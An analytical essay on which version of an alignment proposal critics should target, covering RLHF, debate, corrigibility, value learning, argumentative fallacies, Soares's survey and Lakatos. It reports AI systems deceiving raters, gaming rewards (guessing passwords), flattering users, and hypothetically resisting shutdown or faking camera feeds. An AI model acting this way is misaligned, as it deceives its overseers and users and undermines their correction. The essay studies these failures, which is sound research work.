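# Which version of an alignment proposal a critique should target

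## Four alignment proposals and the forms each one takes

An alignment proposal is a method for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Most proposals exist in several versions, such as an early paper, a simplified mathematical model, a small experiment, a later corrected version and a commercial product. A critic has to pick one to criticise, and often doesn't say which. The choice matters, for example, to the common objection that a system trained on human approval may learn to win that approval by fooling its judges instead of doing the work.

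Critiques usually target reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which addresses the difficulty of writing down a goal. It is hard to write a formula for a graceful backflip, for example, but most people can recognise one. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Others had already trained agents on human ratings, but the standard form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made it work for Atari games and simulated robots. Teaching the backflip took about 900 human judgements, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

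### One objection, three targets

In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a description of a task one or two sentences long, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and takes the probability that a person prefers the first clip to be

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

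Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which turns a predicted probability p into 0.9p + 0.05. That allows for carelessness, because random errors favour neither clip, but not for a rater who makes the same mistake every time. Raters did this with a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping, and raters approved. The objection that judges can be fooled, when applied to this experiment, is therefore about what raters could see from the camera angle. OpenAI dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth.

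The objection to RLHF as a general idea is that people can be misled. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the name for any method that combines collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy (the behaviour under training) against it. They divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF would overcome. Raters' limited view of the scene is a tractable problem, since developers can show them everything the policy observes. Human fallibility is a fundamental one, because nobody can remove it and the training keeps exploiting it. They acknowledge that the line between the two categories is not sharp. Still, the robot hand is a poor example for a critic who wants to prove that RLHF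 cannot work, because they class the problem it illustrates as tractable.

Present-day training pipelines differ again. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage pipeline from Amazon. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, continues with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of tool use, and ends with RLHF. In the reasoning and coding stages, the rewards come from automatic checks of the answer. In the RLHF stage, they come from a learned reward model, and the team collected no new human labels. The policy therefore has hardly any human to fool, and what remains of the objection is that it may game the reward model. Chang and colleagues call this risk "real" and put RLHF last partly to shorten the time that training spends on a learned reward. The stage can still do harm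 because it updates the same parameters as all the others.

Pipelines also differ. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of training on mostly checkable reasoning problems, followed by a short RLHF phase for chat. The pipeline in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) omits RLHF because a program can check the answer to every prompt in the training set, so the objection doesn't apply to that model's reinforcement learning. When pipelines still include preference training, the judge is more often a small neural network than a person, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

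In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers still help improve its models by selecting preferred answers. But the same document describes a reward failure that a critic thinking only of gullible raters would miss, because nobody was fooled. Some training tasks put the model in front of a login screen without giving it the password, and the scoring rewarded guesses such as "admin123". The habit of guessing spread to other computer-use tasks, and Anthropic removed the faulty login tasks for later runs.

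### Debate, corrigibility and value learning

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that honest argument would win. Debate is both a target of the objection and a response to it, because it is meant for work that is too hard for a person to check unaided.

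Corrigibility is the property of not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. The worry is that a system with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong formalized the problem in 2015. One mechanism they examined adjusts the system's goal so that the system expects to do equally well whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button, and so gains nothing by interfering. They found faults in all the candidates they considered, so corrigibility is unusual among the proposals here in being a defined property that still lacked a method for achieving it.

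Value learning has the AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, instead of working towards a goal fixed in advance. It addresses the danger that a system will pursue a fixed goal even if that goal is slightly wrong. An early technical form is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000. It takes examples of someone acting well and works out the reward function that would explain the actions. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

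The four proposals overlap. Christiano and colleagues remark that their method could count as an instance of that 2016 game in which the human's only move is to state a preference. On one reading, then, RLHF is a kind of value learning, and whether a criticism of value learning applies to RLHF depends on which features of the game it targets.

### The levels of a proposal

Each of these names refers to several different kinds of things, which we can sort into five levels, from the most general to the most concrete.

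- The aim. For RLHF, this is to get a system to do what people want when nobody can write it down. Hardly anyone objects to an aim as such, though one can argue that it is unreachable or not worth the cost.
- The family of methods. This is RLHF as Casper and colleagues define it, with the kind of feedback, the raters and the learning algorithm all left open.
- The exact protocol, with its assumptions. The 2017 protocol fixes the length of the clips, the formula for comparisons, the 10% error rate and what the rater sees.
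- The toy model or toy implementation. A toy model is a deliberately simplified mathematical setting in which someone can prove that a proposal works or fails. A toy implementation is a small working build for experiments. For debate, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe trials at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people played the debaters as well as the judge, arguing over tricky physics questions.
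- The deployed system. Here the proposal is one ingredient among many, and the developer may not disclose the proportions.

The last level is the messiest. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The users liked the responses, at least at the moment of clicking, so they were not exactly fooled. The fault lay in how much weight the training gave their approval, and neither the 2017 protocol nor the general definition of RLHF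 includes such a weight.

### The same claim at two levels

Because the levels differ this much, a claim such as "RLHF can't tell real success from faked success" can be true at one level and false at another.

The claim that RLHF can reward deception is true as a theorem about a toy model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies a human who sees only part of what happens. Suppose two states, b and c, look identical to this person. The person's choices can't distinguish them, so the reward function that RLHF infers must give both the same value. If c is worse but easier to reach, training does nothing to discourage it. Naive use of RLHF in this setting leads to two failures. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes results look better than they are. In overjustification, it gives up some true reward to make its good behaviour visible.

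The robot hand fits the model, with b as the hand holding the object and c as the hand hovering in front of it. But after OpenAI drew the white lines, b and c no longer looked the same. The theorem is still true, but its premise no longer describes the protocol, and the claim about that protocol is now false.

In a second case, by contrast, the general claim stands but the experiment offered for it looks weak. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with RLHF and had people check the output under time limits. In one setting, the model answered questions about a long story, and its reward model was trained on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. After RLHF, raters accepted wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%, while the answers became barely more accurate. Wen and colleagues presented this as the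 result of standard practice.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll then examined the code. They reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model never saw the story, and that the model being trained saw a version so short that in 86 to 88% of cases nobody could have worked out the answer from it. When they restored the full story, used a newer base model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. The original team replied that limited information is part of realistic human checking.

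The critique re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When the critics truncated the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell to about chance, yet the bad pattern did not return. So truncation can't fully explain the pattern, although the critique's summary says missing information does.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The ICLR Blogposts critique accepts as "clearly true" that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubts that this experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF, with paid raters, produces models that do so. The experiment is weak evidence for the general claim, which is probably right, and the critique does not show that RLHF is safe.

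Debate has a similar gap. The honest side has a systematic advantage in theoretical models, but in the early free-text trials that Barnes and colleagues ran, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak point. Later debate protocols were designed to prevent this.

### Date, idealisation and strength

Versions differ in three ways, and arguments go wrong when people treat them as one.

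A version's date is its easiest feature to establish. The 2017 experiments with real raters took between half an hour and five hours of human time and then ended. In production, developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF there as an ongoing process rather than a one-time algorithm. A later version can be worse. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after it started replacing the previous one.

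Idealisation is the amount of real-world mess that a version leaves out, and one paper can include versions with different degrees of it. Christiano and colleagues ran their method with human contractors and also with a synthetic judge, a program that could not be fooled because its preferences matched the true reward exactly. Idealising the judge in this way makes the proposal look better. Idealisation can also make a proposal look worse. For example, a toy model in which the human's blind spot never changes leaves out the engineer who notices the blind spot and moves the camera.

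Strength is how well a version stands up to objections, and it means little unless the objection is specified. The protocol with white lines is stronger against the hovering hand, but no stronger against a computer program that passes the rater's simple tests and fails the hard ones. Attacking a weak version as if it were the best available is one of several named faults, of which the straw man is the most familiar.

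### Which version must a critic defeat, and for what purpose?

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that particular model. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while the formal evaluations and user trials looked good. A theorem about RLHF in general would not have settled whether to release the update.

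In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano looks for an alignment method for far more capable systems that would survive the worst plausible case, so he rules out an algorithm as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. In his story about human feedback, an AI system understands the world better than its judges do and finds a plan for making their cameras show a convincing fiction. He didn't know whether or when this would happen, and he didn't need to know for this purpose. The same story gives a company little reason to avoid using human feedback to train a shopping assistant.

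Christiano also notes that failure stories become easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete. This tempts critics to target the exact protocol because it is the quickest to refute, even though the refutation may rule out nothing else. The proposer can always fall back on defending the family or the aim, and is tempted to do so because there is less to refute.

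## Straw men, weak men and iron men

Philosophers of argument have names for the main ways of attacking the wrong version of a position. The most familiar is the straw man, in which a critic misdescribes an opponent's position, refutes the misdescription, and treats the real position as refuted. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on the varieties of this fault, gives an example. One person suggests changing the job interviews that American philosophers hold at a conference, because they are expensive, inconvenient and stressful. Another replies that it would be a mistake to abandon the system completely. That may be true, but the first person only suggested changing it.

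A critic who objected that RLHF assumes human raters are infallible would be attacking a straw man, because the 2017 protocol allowed for random errors. A better objection would be that the protocol neglected consistent errors.

### The weak man and the hollow man

A critic can also go wrong while describing an opponent's arguments correctly. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) analysed a selective form of the straw man, which later writers call the weak man. The critic picks the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and draws a conclusion about the opponent's whole case. Suppose a supporter of local food gives several reasons for buying it: it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, it travels less, and it keeps local farms going. A critic shows that the fuel saved on transport is small and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about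 the fuel, but has not answered the other reasons.

A critique can quote a proposal accurately and still attack a weak man. A critic of RLHF could quote Christiano and colleagues word for word on the robot hand that fooled its raters, which was a real failure. But if the critic concluded from it that RLHF can't tell success from faked success, the argument would be a weak man, because it would treat one experiment with one camera angle as representative of all the others. Readers who verify the quotation may then trust the conclusion more than they should.

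But attacking the weakest part is not always a fault. The reasons for buying local food support the conclusion separately, so losing one does limited damage. Many alignment proposals instead need every part to work. In RLHF, the raters have to judge well, the reward model has to learn their judgements, and the policy has to score well without exploiting a loophole. If one part fails, the method fails, and the proposer can't complain that the critic ignored the parts that work. The proposer can replace the failed part, however, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote at length about how far a refutation extends when that happens.

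In a hollow man, which Scott Aikin and John Casey discussed in 2011, the critic invents a silly position that nobody holds, attributes it to a vaguely defined group and refutes it. Phrases like "some say" are often a sign of a hollow man, because they let the critic avoid naming anyone who could deny holding the position. A critic falsely accused of this can easily answer by naming one person who holds the position.

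### The iron man

Improving an argument can also misrepresent it. Someone replaces another person's flawed argument with a better one, often for the benefit of an audience, and presents the replacement as what that person meant. *Don't Feed The Trolls* introduced the name "iron man" for this, and Aikin and Casey returned to the subject in 2016.

The paper's main example comes from a 2012 television interview. The journalist Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a leading Republican in the US House of Representatives, how his party's opposition to all tax increases fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. That is a different and much more defensible claim, but the blogger used it to accuse Stahl of dishonesty. By improving what Cantor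 had said, the blogger made Stahl's accurate question look like an attack on a straw man.

Not every improvement is a fault, since teachers improve their students' arguments all the time. The paper gives four conditions, any of which makes it one:

- the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed;
- dealing with it would take up time that clearly more important issues need;
- taking this speaker seriously would encourage more bad arguments;
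- the improvement makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

The last condition matters most for alignment, because proposals change over time. Suppose a critic had objected in 2017 that a single camera angle couldn't show raters whether the robot was holding the object. If a defender now replies that raters can judge depth thanks to the white lines OpenAI added, the reply is true of the later version but wrongly implies that the objection was never valid. It would be fairer to say that the critic was right about the earlier version and that the white lines address the objection.

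The other faults also have innocent uses. A music teacher who tells a student that he sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point about intonation, and logic textbooks teach with bad arguments that hardly anyone would make. According to the paper, straw, weak and hollow men become fallacies when a critic uses them to end a discussion too early and to make the opponent look incompetent. For technical proposals, ending the discussion early seems to matter much more than the insult. A critic can be polite about a research group and still use its worst experiment to persuade a funder that its method is a dead end.

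### When a wrong description does no harm

Authors often answer criticism by saying "that isn't my proposal". Even when this is true, the criticism may still hold. An objection usually relies on only a few features of its target. If the real proposal has those features, the objection works against it too, however badly the critic described the rest.

Suppose a critic objects that the raters in the 2017 experiments couldn't see behind the robot's hand, and also says that they watched thirty-second clips, when the clips lasted only a second or two. The mistake doesn't affect the objection, which depends on where the camera was. It would invalidate an objection that long clips make raters bored and careless.

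To judge an author's correction, we can list the features of the proposal that the objection depends on and check whether the correction removes any of them. If it does, that objection no longer applies, though the next one might. If it doesn't, the author has shown that the critic was careless, but the objection still applies.

Sometimes the author replies instead that the proposal was never meant for the purpose the critic assumed. The objection may then be true but unfair to the author. The proposal keeps whatever value it had for its real purpose, but nobody should keep counting it as a solution to the problem the critic had in mind.

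### Should critics attack the strongest version?

A critic who worries about attacking a weak man might target the best available version of the proposal, or build a better one. This is called steelmanning, which means answering the best form of someone's argument, even if that person never put it that way.

The idea is much older than the word. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side of a question don't know even that side well, and that they need to hear the opposing arguments in their most persuasive form. Where no real opponents exist, he wanted people to imagine some. Karl Popper did this at the start of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), his book against the view that social science can discover laws of history and predict its course. He said he had made up arguments for the view that, as far as he knew, its supporters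 had never used, because he wanted a position worth attacking.

Critics steelman an argument because refuting a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, compares the practice to writing software. Programmers often accept a suggestion for their code with changes of their own, and nobody minds. When someone sends Davis a flawed criticism, he wants to fix the flaw and answer the improved version, because it may expose a weakness in his ideas, while he would learn nothing from only rebutting the original.

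Davis was answering Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). The "ITT" is the ideological Turing test, a term Bryan Caplan coined by analogy with Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. People pass Caplan's test if they can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. Bensinger cares about the substance of the view, not imitating anyone's jargon. He thinks steelmanning helps people come up with new ideas, but he doesn't want them to use it in most arguments.

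One problem is that perhaps nobody holds the improved version. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who finds that steelman versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. The improved version may also drop a reason that the author needs. Bensinger quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that when a critic offers to accept a conclusion for a different and better reason, the author may have to refuse, because their later conclusions depend on the original reason.

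Strengthening an alignment proposal can easily defeat its purpose. For example, someone might "strengthen" debate by assuming a judge who can check every step of both sides' arguments. The honest side would then win easily, but there would be no reason to hold the debate, because debate is meant for work that the judge can't check unaided.

The critic also judges what counts as an improvement, using assumptions that may be the ones in dispute. Yudkowsky complains that steelmanning usually produces something weaker than what the other person thinks. When it does, the result is a straw man, even if the critic meant well. Bensinger would prefer that people who want to discuss a different claim say openly that they are changing the subject.

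Davis objects that the ideological Turing test takes a lot of effort to pass. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he thinks that's fine, because he has strong reasons to doubt it and limited time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. But he admits that some people who think they are improving an argument are making it worse, and that the test is the right remedy in those cases.

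Too little steelmanning can also waste time. In a comment under Bensinger's post, one reader recalls spending more than an hour defending the view that free will is compatible with determinism against a religious opponent. The opponent had been objecting to the wording, and said at the very end that the view had to be right in some sense, because people have free will and God still knows the future. The same reader thinks that a philosopher who writes a paper attacking another paper's bad argument should look for a good argument close to it, because readers mainly want to know which conclusions are true.

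I think most of this dispute goes away once it is clear what the critic wants to conclude.

A critic who wants to show that a method can't work has to address the best version anyone can build. If the criticism is that particular researchers overlooked a problem, the critic has to address their actual views, and a better version they never thought of is irrelevant. An openly labelled steelman is not an iron man, because nobody will mistake it for the author's own position.

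### Soares's survey of research plans

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He reviewed about a dozen research directions and concluded that most don't address what he considers a central difficulty.

He calls this difficulty the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, but that its good behaviour won't. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring, but many of the abilities of modern humans accumulated in culture and textbooks instead of genes, and humans went on to invent birth control. An AI system might likewise gain much of its ability outside the training its designers control, and nothing would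 keep its aims aligned while it did so.

In most of the survey, an "imaginary" researcher proposes a plan in a few sentences and Soares answers. The imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt, for example, wants to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting to deceive anyone. Soares replies that nobody knows how to build a system that would reliably keep making diamonds after the turn, even though a diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain lattice. He says truth is a much harder concept, since it involves what the system has communicated to its operators and what they are thinking. Anyone who could keep a system truthful through the turn would therefore have already solved the difficulty, and the plan doesn't explain how to do that.

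Soares acknowledges the weaknesses of this format. He writes that he is probably misunderstanding the proposals and "rounding them to stupider versions of themselves" in some respects, and that the researchers probably wouldn't endorse his summaries. He showed a few of them their dialogues but skipped most because checking had delayed the post. One heading refers to "a fairly straw version" of someone with the intuitions of Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah. He also calls everyone whose plan he discusses virtuous, and hopes commenters will correct his mistakes.

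His defence is that one difficulty defeats most of the plans whatever their details. To meet it, a plan must keep a very capable system pointed at a chosen target after the turn. Some plans assume that all of a system's abilities come from training, some assume that the designers have already hit the target, and some try to avoid building such systems. If he is right, his mistakes about the details are like the mistake about the length of the clips. He makes exceptions for about three approaches that MIRI supports, for work on "natural abstractions", and for very ambitious interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). He thinks these would all help with the difficulty if they succeeded, but he doubts that they will.

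But Soares also draws conclusions about people. He thinks that most of the field, measured by hours of work, isn't trying to solve the problem he expects to be fatal, and that Cotton-Barratt is "failing to engage" with it. The one-difficulty argument can't support these claims on its own, because they depend on what the researchers do and think.

By his own account, some of the dialogues are probably straw men, though he openly labels them as such. They are not hollow, since he names nearly all of his targets. Near the end, however, he mentions people who think an AI needs a compassionate upbringing instead of a goal. He says he is reluctant to name them in case it fixes them in their old views, so readers can't check whether they exist, though they may well.

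### What the researchers replied

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were working on concept extrapolation. AI systems tend to learn simple stand-ins for what people want, and these stop working when the system or its surroundings change. Armstrong and Gorman's test case was a set of pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matches the word, so the labels could refer to either. The unlabelled pictures include mismatches, such as a smiling face with SAD written on it. The algorithm has to detect that two features could explain the labels and produce a candidate goal for each.

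At the request of Armstrong's group, this part of the survey uses real quotations. Soares still thought the group was hoping to get image classifiers "to ask for labels on ambiguous data", which he considered worth doing but shallow. The group replied that asking is a minor part of the method and that it had repeatedly tried to play this part down. The system has to choose among its candidate goals, and it could do so by asking a human, acting conservatively, or throwing out candidates that amount to tampering with its own reward.

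With this correction, Soares's objection no longer applies to the method. The objection was in effect a weak man built from genuine quotations, though his mistake is understandable because Armstrong had written about algorithms that ask for guidance. It is still unclear whether the method would survive a sharp left turn. The group is trying to address this problem, since it wants a system's goals to update whenever its picture of the world changes. But experiments on image classifiers can't show that the updating would keep pace with a sudden jump in ability.

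Soares's account of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was less accurate. ELK is the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In the dialogue, designers train a second system to read the first one's knowledge and warn them when the first starts to contemplate deception, so that further training can remove the habit. Soares objects that abilities which didn't come from training may be hard to correct by training, and that the second system will no longer be able to read the first once the first thinks in unfamiliar concepts.

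An ELK researcher replied that the team explicitly doesn't rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know. The team wants answers only to a narrow set of questions, enough to work out how good the consequences of an action would be. It also doesn't offer ELK as an answer to the sharp left turn. ELK is part of choosing the right goal to train for, whereas the difficulty Soares raises is mostly about whether the system really adopts that goal.

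So Soares had assessed ELK for a task that its own researchers think it can't do. But his point about unfamiliar concepts doesn't depend on that task. If the second system can no longer interpret the first one's thinking, it may get the narrow questions wrong too. The reply shows that the researchers didn't mistake ELK for a complete plan, but it gives no further reason to think ELK would work after the turn.

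The truthful-AI researchers also said that Soares had misunderstood the purpose of their work. The main author of their paper's alignment appendix wrote that training an AI to be truthful is not in itself a plan for any central alignment problem. The appendix had said that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties as other alignment research. But Soares had some basis for his reading, because the appendix had also said that truthfulness on a large enough scale "might provide a solution outright".

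In a separate reply, Cotton-Barratt said he hoped that work on truthful AI would leave society better placed to handle hard problems and attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment. He called the idea of asking a truthful AI for help with alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". He accepted that Soares could criticise him for choosing not to work on the hard part, but not for missing the point. He said he didn't yet see the hard part clearly and feared that a premature attempt would be wasted.

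These replies show that Soares was wrong about Cotton-Barratt, who had thought about the difficulty and decided to work on something else. They don't show that truthfulness would work as a plan for surviving the turn, and the people who proposed it agree that it isn't one. The replies weaken Soares's case against the competence of the people he names, but they give some support to his larger complaint that hardly anyone is working on the problem, because those people say they weren't trying to work on it.

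Soares made the opposite mistake with John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, the idea that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so that people might learn to recognise the same concepts inside an AI. Soares praised this as an attempt to solve the real problem, but he had the imaginary Wentworth confess that he now spent most of his time on a description of human values. Wentworth replied that this had only come up once, in a conversation with Yudkowsky. He was spending most of his time on how AI systems and other minds represent abstractions, and wanted results that he could test on existing systems and prove for new kinds of system.

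Soares hadn't rejected the plan, so it didn't need defending. But he had counted natural abstractions as a promising approach and wrongly believed that nobody was spending much time on it. Because he found so few promising approaches, this small error in judging individual plans matters more in a survey of who is working on what.

Another commenter objected to the whole format and said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases. On this view, critics don't have to pass an ideological Turing test, but they should quote published work so that readers can tell whether the critic is arguing with a stereotype. The advice is good and would have helped with truthful AI, where the appendix contained the disclaimer. It wouldn't have helped with Wentworth, whose supposed plan came from a conversation, though showing him a draft would have caught the error. It didn't help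 with Armstrong, whom Soares quoted at length. A badly documented objection can also still be correct, so poor documentation doesn't show that the plans are sound.

A commenter also defended Eric Drexler, complaining of "ongoing strawmanning" of his ideas. As Soares describes it, Drexler's proposal is to divide AI into separate services, none of which pursues its own goals in the wider world. Soares replies that either the services are too weak to matter, or one of them is capable enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. To answer him, a defender would have to show that a set of services can be both useful enough and safe, which would take more than an accurate description of the proposal. Another commenter did say that people can build pretty useful AI without coming near a sharp left turn, which is the right kind of answer if it's true.

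The survey may also have left out plans that would have done better. Michael Cohen complained that nobody discussed an agent he had designed. He said he could prove that, with one parameter set high enough, the agent would not try to kill everyone and would still eventually reach human-level intelligence. He admitted that the design was impractical as it stood and relied on a strong assumption. This omission alone doesn't overturn Soares's verdict on the field, but a survey that describes every plan correctly can still turn a whole field into a weak man by leaving out its stronger plans.

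### Replies that accept the description

Some of the best replies didn't complain about misdescription. Shah agreed that the plans he considers don't engage much with the sharp left turn. He doesn't expect one and is trying to solve alignment in the situations he does expect. Ngo made only a small correction. The imaginary Ngo says he doesn't see why Soares is worried, but the real Ngo was worried for the same reasons and didn't see why Soares was so confident.

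These replies dispute the turn, the one feature that Soares's defence needs. His defence still holds if he is wrong about the details of a plan. Other commenters attacked his comparison with evolution on the same grounds. One argued that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through how they learn and what they find rewarding, so the way a person's upbringing produces values is a better guide to what training does to an AI. Another pointed out that people told stories, made friends and enjoyed food in prehistoric times and still do, so human behaviour has carried over to modern conditions fairly well, despite birth control. The designers of an AI can also choose its training data, which evolution could not do.

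None of this rules out the turn, and Ngo put roughly 20% on Soares's view. If that is about right, the objection justifies more work on the problem, but not abandoning a plan that would succeed in the other 80% of cases.

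## When a counterexample defeats a whole family of proposals

Soares argued that one difficulty defeats most research plans, whatever their details. Many critics would like a result like this because proposers can always produce another version. Whether a single counterexample can defeat a whole family of proposals depends on what those proposals claim.

### What one failure refutes

Most proposals make a claim of the form "under assumptions A, method M gives property P in every case of class C". For the robot in the 2017 experiments, M is RLHF, P is that the robot really grasps the object, and C is the set of scenes it might work in. A includes the assumption that raters can tell from the video whether the robot is holding anything.

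P (the robot succeeds) fails when the hand only hovers in front of the object. A (raters can tell whether it succeeded) fails too, because raters couldn't judge depth from that camera angle. Strictly speaking, the claim survives, since it predicts success only where raters can tell. But because A was false, the claim gave no reason to trust the robot in this experiment. A critic who says that RLHF failed and a defender who says that RLHF works when its assumptions hold can both be right.

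Now suppose that every assumption holds and the method still fails. How much this refutes depends on how the proposer meant "every case".

- Always. One failure refutes the claim, however strange it is, provided it belongs to C.
- Usually. The claim is that failures make up no more than a small share ε of the cases that come up. One failure refutes it only if that failure is more common than ε, or belongs to a group of failures that is.
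- In the cases that matter. The proposer promises success only in some part of C, such as decisions that could do irreversible harm. A failure outside that part refutes nothing, so the two sides will probably argue about where its boundary lies.

"Usually" also depends on how the cases arise. If an AI system searches through a million plans for the one that raters will like best, its choice isn't a typical plan. A flaw that affects one plan in a million can affect nearly every plan the system chooses if the flaw is what makes the plan look good.

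A family of methods is harder to refute than one method, because its defenders need only one member that works. The critic can show that none always works in either of two ways:

- there is a case c such that every method M in the family fails in c;
- for every method M in the family, there is a case c in which M fails.

The weaker second statement allows a different counterexample for each method, but the critic needs a way to find one for any method a defender might name. Refuting ten methods with ten unrelated counterexamples establishes neither statement, because an eleventh method might survive them all.

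### Lakatos's polyhedra

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) studied how counterexamples affect a theorem in geometry. He wrote it as a conversation between a teacher and pupils in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. They discuss the conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra (solids with flat faces), where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For example, a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

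The teacher's proof has three steps:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

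A pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away only a face. Step 3 is therefore false as stated, although the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the argument without refuting the conclusion. The critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment was also local, since it weakened the evidence without refuting the general claim.

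A global counterexample refutes the conclusion itself. Another pupil describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4 instead of 2. It is also a local counterexample, because nobody can stretch it flat after removing one face.

### Redefining, restricting, and finding the broken step

One pupil wants to give up the conjecture at once. Another, Delta, replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and this is two surfaces. The class then finds two pyramids joined along an edge, for which the total is 3, and Delta adds a clause to his definition to exclude them. He does the same for a star-shaped solid with a total of −6 and for a picture frame with a total of 0. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. One exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as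 anything that satisfies the formula. According to a footnote, the mathematician Baltzer had suggested much the same in 1860.

People can defend RLHF by saying, whenever a system trained with it misbehaves, that the developers didn't do RLHF properly. After enough of these replies, "RLHF" just means RLHF that works, and nobody can learn anything from a failure.

In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta accepts the counterexamples and restricts the claim, first to polyhedra without holes or tunnels, and then to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. The teacher objects that Beta is excluding only the exceptions he has met, so there may be others. The teacher adds that convexity may exclude far too much, since the formula also holds for many solids with dents. Beta chose the restriction without asking why the proof broke down.

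A pupil called Rho denies there are any exceptions. He recounts the star-shaped solid as 60 triangles with 90 edges and 32 corners, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Another pupil accepts this as one interpretation but asks why only the one that suits Rho should count.

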